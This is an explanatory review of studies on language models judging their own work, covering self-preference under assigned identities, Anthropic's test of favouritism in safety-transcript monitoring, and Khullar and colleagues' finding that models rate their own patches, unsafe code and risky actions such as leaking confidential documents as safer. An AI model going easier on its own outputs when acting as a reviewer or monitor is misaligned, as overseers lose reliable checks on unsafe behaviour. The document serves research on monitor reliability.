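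They then asked the models for advice on three invented decisions. An executive wanted an opinion on a job candidate who praised one model and dismissed its rival, a software firm was assessing a security product built on one of the two models, and a hospital was considering a medical chatbot that ran on one of them. In 20 of 24 comparisons, the model rated the option connected with its assigned identity significantly higher. GPT-4o did so in all 12 of its comparisons and Gemini in 8 of 12.

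These differences were much smaller than those in the word task. When the researchers told GPT-4o it was ChatGPT, it gave the candidate who praised GPT an average score of 5.17 and the candidate who praised Gemini 4.98. When they told it it was Gemini, the averages were 5.05 and 5.12. The largest difference was about half a point, for the medical chatbot.

Lehr and colleagues call this pattern "self-love", though they stress that it doesn't imply sentience. A simpler explanation is that a model instructed to be ChatGPT answers in character, and a ChatGPT character would speak well of ChatGPT. Mentioning one of the two names just before the model chooses between them might also affect the choice. A control prompt that mentioned the name without assigning it would help to distinguish these explanations.

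No model in these tasks judges text that it wrote or that the prompt attributes to it. A model could easily favour its maker's name without favouring its own text, or the reverse. For example, it might recommend its maker's chatbot and still find the bug in its own function. Some evidence for this combination comes from the blog post *The Quiet Bundling*, which describes a test in which two coding agents, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code and GPT-5.3 in Codex, did not rate code from their own company more favourably.

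A model's name can also affect scores through its reputation. Chae and colleagues report that Saraf and colleagues (2025) found that the label "Claude" raised scores from three commercial judges, while "Gemini" lowered them. Claude therefore seemed to favour itself and Gemini to undervalue itself, but both may have been responding to the names as any other judge would. Chae and colleagues therefore avoided names in their own labels.

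### Models that mark themselves below their peers

*Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from the payments company Visa, found that two of five models gave their own work lower scores than the other models gave it. Each model wrote one set of explanations of what makes a merchant a low or high risk for fraud, refunds and disputed payments, covering five levels of risk. All five models then scored every set ten times on a ten-point scale, first with the name of the model that wrote it and then with names like "Expert 1" instead.

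The researchers took each model's score for its own text and subtracted the average score the other four judges gave that text. GPT-5.1, for example, gave itself 8.80 when it could see the names, while the others gave it an average of 9.13, a difference of −0.33. The researchers also asked 26 payments experts to score the five texts without knowing which models had written them. The last column compares the score each model gave itself when names were visible with the experts' average for the same text.

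| Model | Own score minus other judges', names shown | Own score minus other judges', names hidden | Own score minus experts', names shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | −0.33 | −0.30 | −0.01 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.31 | −0.16 | +0.20 |
| Perplexity Sonar | +0.21 | +0.15 | +0.79 |
| Grok 4 | +0.71 | +0.60 | +1.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.77 | +0.56 | +1.14 |

GPT-5.1 gave its own text almost exactly the experts' score, and Claude scored its own slightly higher than the experts did. They seem too hard on themselves when compared with the other models because the models as a group scored the texts 0.46 points higher than the experts did. Claude also scored GPT-5.1's text 0.33 points below the other judges' average, about as far below as it scored its own, so it seems to be a stricter judge in general and not especially critical of itself.

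The experts' ratings are also an imperfect measure of quality. Wang and colleagues checked each model's assignment of merchant categories to risk levels against four years of payment data. Claude's assignments matched the data best. GPT-5.1's matched less well than Gemini's or Grok's, even though the experts had rated GPT-5.1's text above both. This comparison covers only the choice of categories, while the experts also judged how clear and useful the explanations were.

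Hiding the names reduced the gap between the score a model gave itself and the scores its peers gave it by about a quarter on average, so most of the gap doesn't depend on the visible name. No model went from scoring itself higher than its peers did to scoring itself lower, or the reverse. But the gap can hide a name's effect on how a model scores itself, because the other judges see the names too. GPT-5.1 scored itself slightly higher with its name (8.80) than without it (8.72). The other judges' average for GPT-5.1 rose slightly more when they saw the name, so by the researchers' measure the name made GPT-5.1 look more self-critical.

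"Expert 1" may not be a neutral label, since it suggests a qualified human author. Chae and colleagues cite earlier work showing that LLM judges prefer text attributed to an expert over text attributed to a person, a language model or an unknown source. Their own study also covers only five texts, one from each model. Scoring each text ten times shows how consistent a judge is, but not whether it would treat another text it wrote the same way.

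### Anthropic's test with safety transcripts

Developers have reason to test for this bias because they use their own models to help check new ones. Anthropic relies on Claude models to read transcripts of a new model's behaviour and report anything unsafe, and this check would be weaker if they were too lenient toward other Claude models. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports Anthropic's pre-release tests of the model, therefore includes a test for favouritism.

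Anthropic had a weaker model from its Haiku line produce transcripts of an AI agent at work. In some of them, the agent did something unacceptable, such as giving itself extra permissions or misleading the user. The prompt attributed each transcript to either Claude or another leading model, and the model under test then scored how safe the agent's behaviour was. None of the tested models had written the transcripts, so any favouritism could not come from a model recognising its own work.

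Claude Haiku 4.5 was more lenient when it was told the agent was Claude, especially if the system prompt reminded it that it was Claude too. This fits the finding by Lehr and colleagues that models show more self-preference once told who they are. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed noticeable favouritism in three of four versions of the test. For Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the difference was less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. For an earlier version of Mythos Preview, it was less than 0.1 and not statistically distinguishable from zero.

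The label named the Claude family but did not identify the judge as the author, so this tests bias toward a model family more than self-attribution. Anthropic also compared the two labels only with each other, without an unlabelled transcript as a baseline. A small difference could mean that neither label had much effect, or that both moved the score in the same direction.

### Why the size of the effect varies

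Khullar and colleagues found that ratings were nearly the same whether the prompt attributed an action to the judge, to another model or to nobody. Ratings did become more lenient when the action was placed in an earlier assistant turn. The choice of baseline alone doesn't explain why these results differ from those of Chae and colleagues, since Khullar and colleagues also included a condition without attribution.

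The task is a more plausible reason. Code either passes its tests or fails them, and a transcript either shows an agent taking extra permissions or doesn't, so the text largely determines the score. Judges have no comparable test for the originality of a set of story elements, so a label could affect that score more. Guey and Bougault's finding of little or no self-preference when a program could check the revisions fits this explanation. So do some of the separate scores from Chae and colleagues, where the label moved originality by 0.53 points but coherence, for which a judge can look for contradictions, by only 0.29. Tellability fits less well, since it is at least as subjective as originality but moved by only 0.32. Chae and colleagues did not test any task with checkable answers, and the studies that did used other models and prompts, so the role of the task remains a reasonable guess.

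Chae and colleagues and Khullar and colleagues both asked judges to rate one item at a time, so the rating format does not explain their disagreement. The format does affect how large a preference looks. When Lehr and colleagues made GPT-4o choose between two names, even a slight preference could decide every choice, and the results came close to 100%. When the same model rated job candidates, its preference was a fraction of a point. A label could likewise decide a close comparison between two texts while hardly changing either text's score.

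False labels did not weaken the effect in either study that compared them with true ones. But the judges in the experiments by Chae and colleagues had little reason to doubt a label, because the selections consisted of ready-made sentences and another model had rewritten the proposals. In an ordinary review, the text keeps its author's style. If a model can recognise that style, it might give less weight to a label that contradicts it, so a false "you wrote this" could have less effect than it did on the story selections.

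## Showing the text as the model's own earlier turn

Khullar and colleagues found a much larger effect when they moved code into the model's own part of the conversation than when they stated who had written it. The move also made the ratings less reliable for telling which code worked.

Telling a model who wrote a text usually moved its average ratings by no more than half a point on a scale from 0 to 10, or 5% of the scale. The labels used by Chae and colleagues moved scores by 5% to 10% of their scale, so the two studies' findings on labels may differ less than their conclusions suggest.

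### Three ways to ask about one patch

Khullar and colleagues had models rate the correctness of patches (sets of changes to a program) in three conditions. In the baseline, the patch appeared unlabelled in a new conversation. In the previous-turn condition, it appeared in an earlier assistant turn. In the same-turn condition, the model rated the patch in the same reply in which it wrote the patch. The same-turn prompt refers to "your patch", so that condition combines an explicit label of authorship with the patch's position in the conversation.

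All three prompts contain the same marking guide. A patch that deals with the main problem but has flaws gets 5 or 6, and one that should pass every test gets 9 or 10. (The printed prompt starts the scale at 1, although the researchers describe their ratings as running from 0 to 10.)

Khullar and colleagues report on ten models but list eleven: Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o, three sizes of GPT-5 and the two open-weight gpt-oss models. GPT-4o is missing from their ranking. All eleven date from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may behave differently.

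For the main experiment, the researchers took problems from SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports from public software projects. Each problem comes with tests that a correct patch must pass, so judging a patch doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. They kept only problems that a weaker Llama model had failed to solve, because they wanted plausible wrong patches.

A second coding test measured how the model judged security. The researchers planted comments in the project files that encouraged unsafe code, kept the patches in which the model had followed them, and asked the model how risky each patch was and whether the project should accept it. Two further tests covered actions on a computer. In one, models rated the risk of actions such as responding to a fraudulent email. In the other, a model with access to a company's email could pass on confidential documents. Simpler tests used essays,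 short stories and multiple-choice questions.

### What happens to an approval gate

Khullar and colleagues use AUROC, the "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", to measure how well the ratings separate working patches from broken ones. The curve shows what share of the working patches and what share of the broken ones would get through at each possible pass mark. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch has a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one, with a tie counting as half. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge that rates at random scores 0.5.

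When a model rated its own patches with the baseline prompt, AUROC was 0.99. It fell to 0.92 when the patches appeared in an earlier assistant turn and to 0.89 when the model wrote and rated them in one reply. The ratings put about 1 in 100 pairs of patches in the wrong order at baseline, and about 8 or 11 in 100 when the context showed that the patches were the model's own.

Khullar and colleagues are inconsistent about which model this was. They name Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge in the text, but in the caption to the chart of these ratings, GPT-5 rates its own code and Claude Sonnet 4 is the outside judge. The caption is more specific, so the drop from 0.99 to 0.89 is probably GPT-5's. Either way, the drop is a result for one judge and shouldn't be taken to represent all ten models.

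An invented example shows how a drop of this size can affect a gate that approves every patch rated 7 or more. Suppose a model has written 100 working patches and 100 broken ones. When the patches appear in its own earlier turn, the model rates each working patch one point above its neutral rating and each broken patch three points above. The table gives the number of patches at each rating.

| Rating | Working, neutral | Working, own turn | Broken, neutral | Broken, own turn |
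|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 7 | 40 | 0 | 5 | 30 |
| 8 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 15 |
| 9 | 20 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 5 |

The gate approves all the working patches and 5 broken ones when the patches are presented neutrally. When they appear in the model's own turn, it approves 50 broken ones.

There are 100 × 100 = 10,000 ways to pair a working patch with a broken one. In the neutral condition, the only imperfect pairs are 200 ties at a rating of 7, so

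AUROC = 1 − (½ × 200) / 10,000 = 0.99

In the model's own turn, the broken patch has the higher rating in 400 pairs and ties in 700, so

AUROC = 1 − (400 + ½ × 700) / 10,000 = 0.925

Raising the pass mark only partly solves the problem. At 8, the gate still approves 20 broken patches. At 9, that number falls back to 5, but the gate now rejects 40 working patches. Broken patches gain more points than working ones, which halves the gap between their average scores from 4 points to 2.

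Khullar and colleagues found the same kind of inequality in real ratings, where broken patches gained more than working ones. They interpret this as a bias that is stronger for worse work. The scale's upper limit may explain part of the difference, since a patch that already scores 9 can gain only one more point. The cause makes no difference to someone who relies on the gate, because the ratings of broken and working patches overlap either way.

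### Approving unsafe code and excusing risky actions

In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve a patch that followed the planted comments when the patch appeared as its own work. This shows that the change in ratings carries over to decisions. The researchers kept only unsafe patches, so we can't tell whether the model also became more generous to safe ones.

The tests with computer actions produced the largest changes in single ratings. In the email simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated disclosing confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk under the baseline prompt and 0 when the action appeared as its own. Reversals in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common.

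That comparison is useful because random variation alone should produce reversals in both directions. But the comparison probably exaggerates the bias. If most of the actions are dangerous, most baseline ratings are near the top of the scale, and few could rise from 0 to 10. Rating every action twice with the baseline prompt would show how many large drops occur by chance. Chance seems unlikely to explain many falls from 9 to 0.

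The researchers also excluded cases in which a model refused to accept that it had taken a harmful action, or replaced the action with a safer one. There was some reason to do this, because a model that disowns an action can't usefully rate it as its own. But models may have been most critical in these cases. If so, the average over the remaining cases overstates how lenient models are toward harmful actions shown in their own turn.

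### The same position with another model's code

A sceptic could object that the baseline prompt elicits more criticism for reasons unrelated to authorship. A model might be more critical when told "Here is a proposed patch" than when asked a follow-up question in a friendly conversation.

Khullar and colleagues tested this by having each model in a group rate patches by every model in the group, including itself. The judges rated the patches with both the baseline prompt and the prompts that imply self-authorship. For each pair of judge and writer, the researchers calculated how much the rating changed between the two kinds of prompt. The change was largest when the judge had written the code and often disappeared when another model had. If the prompts simply made judges more lenient, ratings should have risen regardless of who wrote the code.

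This is the most important result in the study, because it means that placing a text in the judge's own turn is usually not enough to make the judge lenient. The other model's patch also appeared there. Style alone can't explain the change either. The judge seems to become lenient only when it really wrote the text and the conversation also presents the text as its own.

An inconsistency in the paper weakens this argument. In the main text, the researchers say they placed other models' work in the judge's turn, but in an appendix they say they told the judge that a different model had produced it. If the judge was told this, its lack of leniency toward other models' code would be much less surprising, because the prompt would have removed both the self-attribution and the familiar text. The main text's description fits the rest of the study better, but the published prompts don't show which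 description is correct.

In an online discussion of the results, Gabriel Wu asked whether models go easier on their own actions than on those of other models. Wu works on "confessions", a method in which a model reports its own misbehaviour after it has answered, so the question matters directly to his work. A plain comparison could mislead, he pointed out, because the models' actions may differ in quality. For two models A and B, he therefore suggested comparing two averages:

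own = ½ [*S*(A, A) + *S*(B, B)]

other = ½ [*S*(A, B) + *S*(B, A)]

where *S*(A, B) is how suspicious judge A finds B's actions on average. Each model appears once as judge and once as writer in both averages, so a strict judge or a bad writer raises both by the same amount. Suppose A gives its own actions 3 and B's 5, while B gives its own 4 and A's 6. The averages are 3.5 and 5.5, and the 2 points between them are leniency toward one's own actions.

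Khullar replied with a chart of the ratings. Under the baseline prompt, models were about as strict with their own code as with other models' code, and a difference appeared only when the code was shown in the judge's own turn. Wu took this to mean that the answer was clearly yes for the format that confessions use. The chart also suggests that familiar style, without any sign of authorship, did little to raise a model's ratings of its own code in these tests.

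Wu also wondered whether the problems were too easy or the judges too poor, because nearly all the judges gave GPT-5's patches lower marks than those written by GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model, and the marks differed little between writers. These results are hard to reconcile with an AUROC of 0.99, which requires a judge that almost always scores working patches above broken ones. Perhaps only some judges are that good. If so, the drop to 0.89 shows how position affects a very capable judge, and its effect on a mediocre judge's approvals is less certain.

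The comparison across models suggests that repetition alone doesn't explain the bias, because seeing the text twice should have raised the ratings of another model's code too. The bias also doesn't depend on the model seeing the steps that led up to the text, since it appears in models that reason before they write even though the researchers removed that reasoning before asking for a rating. Seeing those steps may still strengthen the bias.

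### Why tests on fixed examples mislead

A developer who wants to know whether a model can review code will usually collect some patches, label them as good or bad, and have the model rate them. This test is inexpensive and repeatable, and can be used on every new model. But the patches come from other models or from people, and Khullar and colleagues often found little or no bias on such texts. The test can therefore accurately measure the model's ability to find faults but still be a poor guide to how it will rate its own work.

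Suppose the developer of the invented gate tests it on another model's patches, in the product's conversation format. The gate approves 5 of 100 broken patches, which the developer finds acceptable, so the pass mark stays at 7. In the product, the model reviews patches it has just written, and the gate approves 50 of 100 broken ones. The test could not have warned the developer because it used patches from a different model.

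Khullar and colleagues illustrate the same problem with an AUROC of 0.99 for off-policy patches against 0.89 and 0.92 for on-policy ones. These figures are weaker evidence than the comparison across models because, if the caption is right, the judge changed along with the origin of the code, from Claude Sonnet 4 for off-policy patches to GPT-5 for on-policy ones. They also report an off-policy figure for the same-turn condition, although they say elsewhere that they present no such results. The strongest comparison is between GPT-5's scores of 0.99 and 0.89, if the judge was GPT-5, because both scores come from the same judge and the same patches.

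Fixed examples can still reveal the bias. In the 200 scenarios with fraudulent emails and similar hazards, the researchers had written the actions into the conversation, and the risk ratings still fell. Some models were also more lenient toward other models' unsafe code or stories when these appeared in their own turn. Finding a bias in a fixed test is therefore informative, but finding none is little evidence about self-review.

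Asking for a rating as a follow-up question is easy to build and saves money, since the service can reuse the computation it has already done on the conversation. Khullar and colleagues note that moving the action to a new conversation is a fairly easy way to avoid the failure. Developers who keep the follow-up format should at least test it on text the model has just written. Even that may not be enough for a coding agent that works for hours, because the study used only short, simple tasks. In long sessions, many steps separate the writing from the review, and the software may replace early turns with a summary.

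### More reasoning before the rating

A model that answers immediately may be lenient because it hasn't looked closely. To test this, Khullar and colleagues varied how many tokens Claude Sonnet 4 could use for hidden reasoning before it rated the risk of unsafe code. Raising the limit did not consistently reduce the bias.

This is compatible with the results of Chen and colleagues, whose judges chose their own wrong answers much less often when they could reason first. Those judges had to work out which of two answers was right, and reasoning helps with that. The models tested by Khullar and colleagues could usually detect the fault already, since they gave the same code a worse rating under the baseline prompt, so they had less to gain from extra reasoning.

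In some cases the bias did weaken with longer reasoning. The researchers suggest that the conversation then looks less like something the model would have written, perhaps because the earlier reasoning is missing when the model gives its rating. These results come from one model and one kind of task, so they don't rule out that reasoning helps elsewhere.

### Essays, questions and the 2025 version

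*Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer* (2025), an earlier version of this work written for a workshop at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, had no tests with code. Its main result came from 65 high-risk scenarios in which the researchers made it appear that the model had just done something unsafe on a computer. On a scale from 0 to 100, the model rated the action's risk at 82 on average when it judged the action in isolation and 61 when the action appeared in its own earlier turn. The abstract describes this as "20% less risky", but the drop is about 20 points, or about a quarter of the original rating.

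The effects were smaller and less consistent in the tests with open questions and essays. When models rated the correctness of their own written answers in the same turn, they raised the rating in 34% of cases, lowered it in 16% and left it unchanged in half. The average gain was 0.97 points out of 10.

Multiple-choice questions allow a tighter test of whether a model favors an answer because it chose it or only because the answer appears in its turn. The model first rated every option, then chose one, then rated them all again. In other runs, the researchers filled in a choice for it. They report that ratings rose more for options the model had picked itself, which points to something specific to its own choice. The model raised its correctness rating for its chosen answer in 65% of cases and lowered it in 30%. Ratings also rose on invented questions with no correct option, so a model can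 rate its choice higher afterwards even without a good reason for making it.

Khullar and colleagues say that models usually rated a harmful essay as less harmful when it appeared to be their own. But their ranking of ten models from "self-sycophantic" to "self-critical" seems to show the opposite, since seven have negative values and are labelled self-critical. Gemma 3 27B comes last, at −2.42 points. The values are probably changes in the harmfulness rating, which would mean that negative values indicate leniency and the labels are reversed. Gemma would then be the most lenient of the ten, which fits the researchers' remark that smaller and open-weight models tend to show larger shifts.

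Both versions of the study have the same ranking, but the researchers describe the essays differently. In 2026 they classed the essays as off-policy and gave this as the reason for the weaker effect. In 2025 they implied that the rating models had generated most of the texts outside the computer scenarios. If the 2025 description is correct, the weaker effect on essays needs another explanation.

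Moving from essays to code changed the conclusions. In the 2025 version, self-attribution lowered the harmfulness ratings of essays overall but left their relative ranking almost the same, so a different pass mark could correct the shift. In the 2026 tests, which had an independent measure of quality, the ranking itself got worse. The 2025 version also could not separate the effect of a text's position from the effect of its origin. The 2026 version separated them by comparing results across models, and this was its central result.

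Both versions conclude that the effect is strongest when the model writes and rates in the same turn, but the evidence for this is mixed. AUROC fell furthest in the same-turn condition. But in the 2025 computer scenarios, the average risk rating fell by 15.6 points when the model rated in the same turn and by 20.4 when it rated in a later turn. In 2026, approvals of unsafe code also increased most when the model rated in a later turn. The same-turn results may understate the effect, because the researchers used patches from runs in which the model had not been asked for a rating, so it wrote them in a slightly different context. For now, there is little basis for choosing one format over the other.

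### What could cause the leniency

Khullar and colleagues describe the effect as a kind of commitment, in which producing a text biases the model's later judgement of it. They compare it with choice-supportive bias, people's tendency to think better of an option once they have chosen it. Models learn from human writing, so they may have learned to imitate people who defend their decisions. However, a model that was only imitating a defensive author should defend any text shown as its own earlier turn, unless it can tell that the text came from elsewhere. The researchers leave the mechanism open.

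Li and colleagues looked for a trace of authorship in 25 open-weight models by placing the same message in an assistant, user or system turn and comparing the models' activations. In 13 of the models, the activations for the assistant version differed clearly from those for the other two, a distinction the researchers call a self-index. Seven of these 13 could also identify the message as their own. For example, when asked who had written the message, Qwen3.8-27B answered "you" with a probability of 0.77 if it was in the model's own turn and at most 0.07 if it was elsewhere. No model could identify its own message without the self-index.

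The researchers then replaced a small part of the activations for the assistant message with the values from the user version. In all the edited models, the claim of authorship nearly disappeared. The edit also changed how some models played a game in which their role depended on who had written an earlier message, although nobody asked them about authorship. So a model can act on the mark without being asked who wrote what, which it would have to do for the mark to make its ratings more lenient.

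But the self-index responds to the text's position, regardless of who wrote it. If it alone caused the leniency, the judge should rate another model's patch in the assistant turn as generously as its own. Khullar and colleagues often found that it didn't. The judge must also be responding to some other property of its own text, perhaps its predictability.

A second candidate is a pull toward consistency. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, asked 22 open-weight models pairs of yes-or-no questions about the same thing, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is physically demanding. He filled in the first answer as "Yes" or "No" in the model's own turn and measured how this one word changed the second answer. The size of the change is

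*κ* = *ℓ*(second answer | first was Yes) − *ℓ*(second answer | first was No)

where *ℓ* is the log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of "Yes" divided by that of "No". A positive *κ* means that the first answer pulls the second the same way.

In every model, most of this influence depended on a single direction in the activations, which was the same for questions about food, animals, activities and social groups. When Armstrong removed it, at most 17% of the effect remained. But the models used this information in different ways. In some, a "Yes" made a later "Yes" less likely for many questions, and in one small Qwen model, changing the system prompt reversed the effect. If self-review relies on something similar, that could help explain why the bias differs so much between models and settings. Armstrong chose the earlier answers himself and never had the models rate them, so although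 his results show a way an earlier turn can steer a later judgement, they don't show that it makes the judgement lenient.

The two gpt-oss models are suited to a direct test of the first idea because they appear in both the study of the self-index and the study of self-attribution bias. Researchers could remove the mark from a patch that one of the models had written and ask that model to rate it. If the model no longer claimed authorship and no longer rated the patch leniently, the mark would be part of the cause of the leniency.

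## How sure a model is of its own answer, and when it gives way

Users often ask a model how sure it is to decide whether to rely on its answer. Models tend to report more confidence in an answer when it appears in their own turn than when the same answer appears in the user's turn. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, call this ownership bias. It resembles the leniency that Khullar and colleagues found when models rated code in their own turn. But models also abandon many correct answers as soon as a user objects, which doesn't look like excessive trust in their own words.

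### Confidence and accuracy

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the answers to which it gives 80% confidence, about 80% should be correct. The usual measure of how far a model falls short of this is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, an analyst sorts the answers into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its share of correct answers:

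ECE = Σ (|*B*<sub>*m*</sub>| / *N*) × |acc(*B*<sub>*m*</sub>) − conf(*B*<sub>*m*</sub>)|

The sum runs over all the bins. *N* is the total number of answers, |*B*<sub>*m*</sub>| is the number in bin *m*, acc is the share of answers in that bin that are correct, and conf is their average confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues use ten bins, each ten percentage points wide.

Suppose a model gives 200 answers, and 40 of them fall in the bin for 80% to 90% confidence, with an average confidence of 85%. Only 24 of the 40 (60%) are correct. The gap is 25 percentage points and the bin holds a fifth of the answers, so it adds 5 points to the expected calibration error (ECE). Underconfidence raises the ECE as much as overconfidence of the same size.

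Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues first tested whether chat models are badly calibrated because of their training or because of the chat format. They gave multiple-choice questions from MMLU to a small and a large model from each of three open-weight families (Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3). For each model, they tested the base version and the instruction-tuned version, the latter both with and without its chat template. They measured confidence as the probability the model assigned to each answer letter.

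The base models had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 6.2%. Instruction tuning raised it by 13.1 points, and the chat template added another 2.7. Accuracy also rose at each step, by 3.7 and 1.1 points, so the tuned models answered more questions correctly, but their confidence was a worse guide to which answers to trust. Most of the increase in ECE came from tuning, though the balance varied by model. The template added 4.9 points for the smaller Llama, almost as much as tuning did (5.1), but only 0.2 for the smaller Qwen, where tuning had added nearly 20.

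### The same answer in two places

In the experiment on ownership bias, the researchers showed the tuned models a question with one of its four options as the answer, placed either in an assistant turn or in the user's message. They did this for every option and measured the model's confidence in the answer in three ways. For the first, called P(True), they asked whether the answer was correct and took the probability that the model gave to the word "true". For the second, they asked for a percentage. For the third, they had the model choose from seven expressions ranging from "very low" to "very high", which they converted to evenly spaced numbers from 0 to 1.

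They also used GSM8K (school mathematics problems with numerical answers), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and a version of MMLU without listed options. GPT-5.2 was tested only on the multiple-choice version of MMLU. The table shows how many percentage points higher the average confidence was when the answer appeared in the assistant turn.

| Questions | P(True) | Percentage | Verbal scale |
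|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, six open-weight models | 15.8 | 18.1 | 26.8 |
| GSM8K, six open-weight models | 19.5 | 10.1 | 13.5 |
| TruthfulQA, six open-weight models | 9.4 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| Open-ended MMLU, six open-weight models | 7.5 | 16.5 | 19.6 |
| MMLU, GPT-5.2 | 7.6 | 11.2 | 22.2 |

The average gaps all go in the same direction, but their size depends heavily on the model and the method. On the verbal scale, the gap ranged from 2.5 points for the larger Llama to 46.1 for the larger Qwen on multiple-choice MMLU. With P(True), that Qwen model had the smallest gap of the six, at 7.0 points. The gap measured with one method therefore doesn't reliably predict the gap another method would find in the same model.

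The answers in the assistant turn also had a higher ECE, by 9.8 points with P(True), 17.9 with percentages and 26.1 on the verbal scale. For GPT-5.2, the differences were 7.7, 8.7 and 11.3 points. Since exactly one of the four options is right, a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, it added up to 198–315% in the assistant turn and 135–243% in the user turn. The models were thus overconfident in both turns, but more so in the assistant turn.

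But the lower ECE in the user turn partly reflects how the experiment counts answers. Only one of the four options is right, so average confidence should be 25%, and anything that lowers confidence overall brings the average closer to 25%. A model that gave 25% to every option would have an ECE of zero, but its confidence wouldn't help the user pick out the right answer.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also report the Brier score, which reveals a model of this kind. It is the average squared difference between the confidence in an answer and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and the model that always said 25% would score 0.19. With answers in the assistant turn, the six models averaged 0.30, 0.55 and 0.43 on the three methods. Moving the answers to the user turn lowered the averages to 0.21, 0.35 and 0.18. These are large improvements,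 but only the verbal scale's 0.18 beats the uninformative model's score, and only slightly. Some individual results were much better, such as the larger Qwen's 0.06 on the verbal scale.

In ordinary use, a model gives only its preferred answer. The tuned models' preferred answers on MMLU were right between 58% and 83% of the time, so high confidence in them could be justified, and cutting that confidence by 20 points might make it too low. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues don't report calibration for the preferred answers alone, so it is uncertain how much users would gain.

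### Answers the model would not have chosen

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats its own answer as reliable because it assumes it would have answered differently if it had been unsure. But the models in the multiple-choice experiment wrote none of the answers. The researchers inserted all four options in turn, and a model would have chosen at most one of them. The gap still appeared, so it can't depend on the model having produced the answer.

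This seems to conflict with the results for code, where placing a patch in the judge's own turn mattered most if the judge had really written it and often made no difference if another model had. The length of the text may explain the difference, because a patch carries many traces of its author's habits and a single letter is too short to show any. The only sign that "C" is not the model's own answer is that the model would have picked another letter. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues could compare the gap for each model's preferred option with the gap for the other three to test whether having really chosen an answer adds to the effect.

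Their results for individual answers do resemble those for code in one respect. The gap was largest for some wrong answers, in which the models had almost no confidence when the answers appeared in the user turn but up to 60% when they appeared in the models' own turn. In the study by Khullar and colleagues, broken patches likewise gained more than working ones. In both cases, the answers that most needed criticism benefited most from their position, although they also had the most room to rise.

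The two prompts differ in wording and structure as well as in the answer's position, though Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe position as the only difference. In the assistant version of the percentage and verbal-scale prompts, one user message tells the model to answer the question, and a second asks how confident it is that "your answer" is correct. In the user version, a single message introduces a multiple-choice question "(with answer)" and asks about "the answer", without telling the model to answer the question. The assistant version therefore attributes the answer to the model both by position and by the words "your answer".

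The word "your" probably doesn't explain a gap of 18 or 27 points, since stated labels usually moved quality ratings much less than that. But labels may affect confidence differently. Asking about "the answer" in both versions would show whether the wording contributes to the gap.

It is also unclear how much of the gap comes from higher confidence in the assistant turn and how much from lower confidence in the user turn. Running the tuned models without a chat template gives a rough baseline, because the answer then belongs to neither speaker. The table shows average ECE on MMLU, in per cent, for this baseline and for both turns.

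| Presentation | P(True) | Percentage | Verbal scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chat template | 27.2 | 54.9 | 45.3 |
| Answer in the assistant turn | 28.8 | 60.8 | 50.1 |
| Answer in the user turn | 19.0 | 42.9 | 24.0 |

Placing the answer in the assistant turn made calibration slightly worse than the baseline, while placing it in the user turn made it much better. Much of the model's apparent extra trust in its own answers may therefore be extra doubt about answers in the user's message. Chae and colleagues found a similar imbalance with the labels they tested. The comparison is only approximate, because removing the template changes the whole prompt and ECE doesn't measure confidence directly.

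### Hiding the first answer

If seeing its own answer makes a model more confident, hiding the answer should make the model more likely to change its mind. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues tested this in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), using questions about the latitude of cities. A model chose between two latitudes, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak, and the researchers calculated its confidence from the probabilities of the two answers. They then asked the model for a final choice, either showing its first answer in the conversation or replacing it with "xx" so that the model had no record of it.

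Before the final choice, the user's message reported what another language model had answered and how accurate that model was, from 50% to 100%. The researchers invented this adviser, so they could make it agree with the first answer or contradict it. In a third condition, the message gave "xx" instead of the adviser's answer.

Gemma 3 12B, the main model in the study, changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. When the first answer was visible and the model received no advice, it never changed its answer. This alone doesn't show bias, because the model had no new reason to change. But seeing the answer also raised its confidence by about 21 percentage points, even though this gave it no new information about the city. With the answer hidden and no advice, its confidence was almost perfectly calibrated.

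Kumaran and colleagues call this a choice-supportive bias, a term from psychology that Khullar and colleagues also use. *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, which covers 19 models, similarly reports that models may evaluate options in favor of their initial choices.

The effect depended on whom the answer was attributed to. When the researchers told Gemma that the first answer came from another language model of similar size, Gemma changed the answer in 33.2% of cases when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden, not a significant difference. The printed changes to the prompt affect only the user's message, so the answer apparently stayed in the assistant turn, and the stated label cancelled the effect of that position.

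This strengthens the doubt about the comparison across models by Khullar and colleagues, whose judges may have seen a similar label. But the evidence from Gemma also has a weakness, because the new message described the other model's accuracy as unknown. Gemma may have set the answer aside for that reason, which has little to do with ownership.

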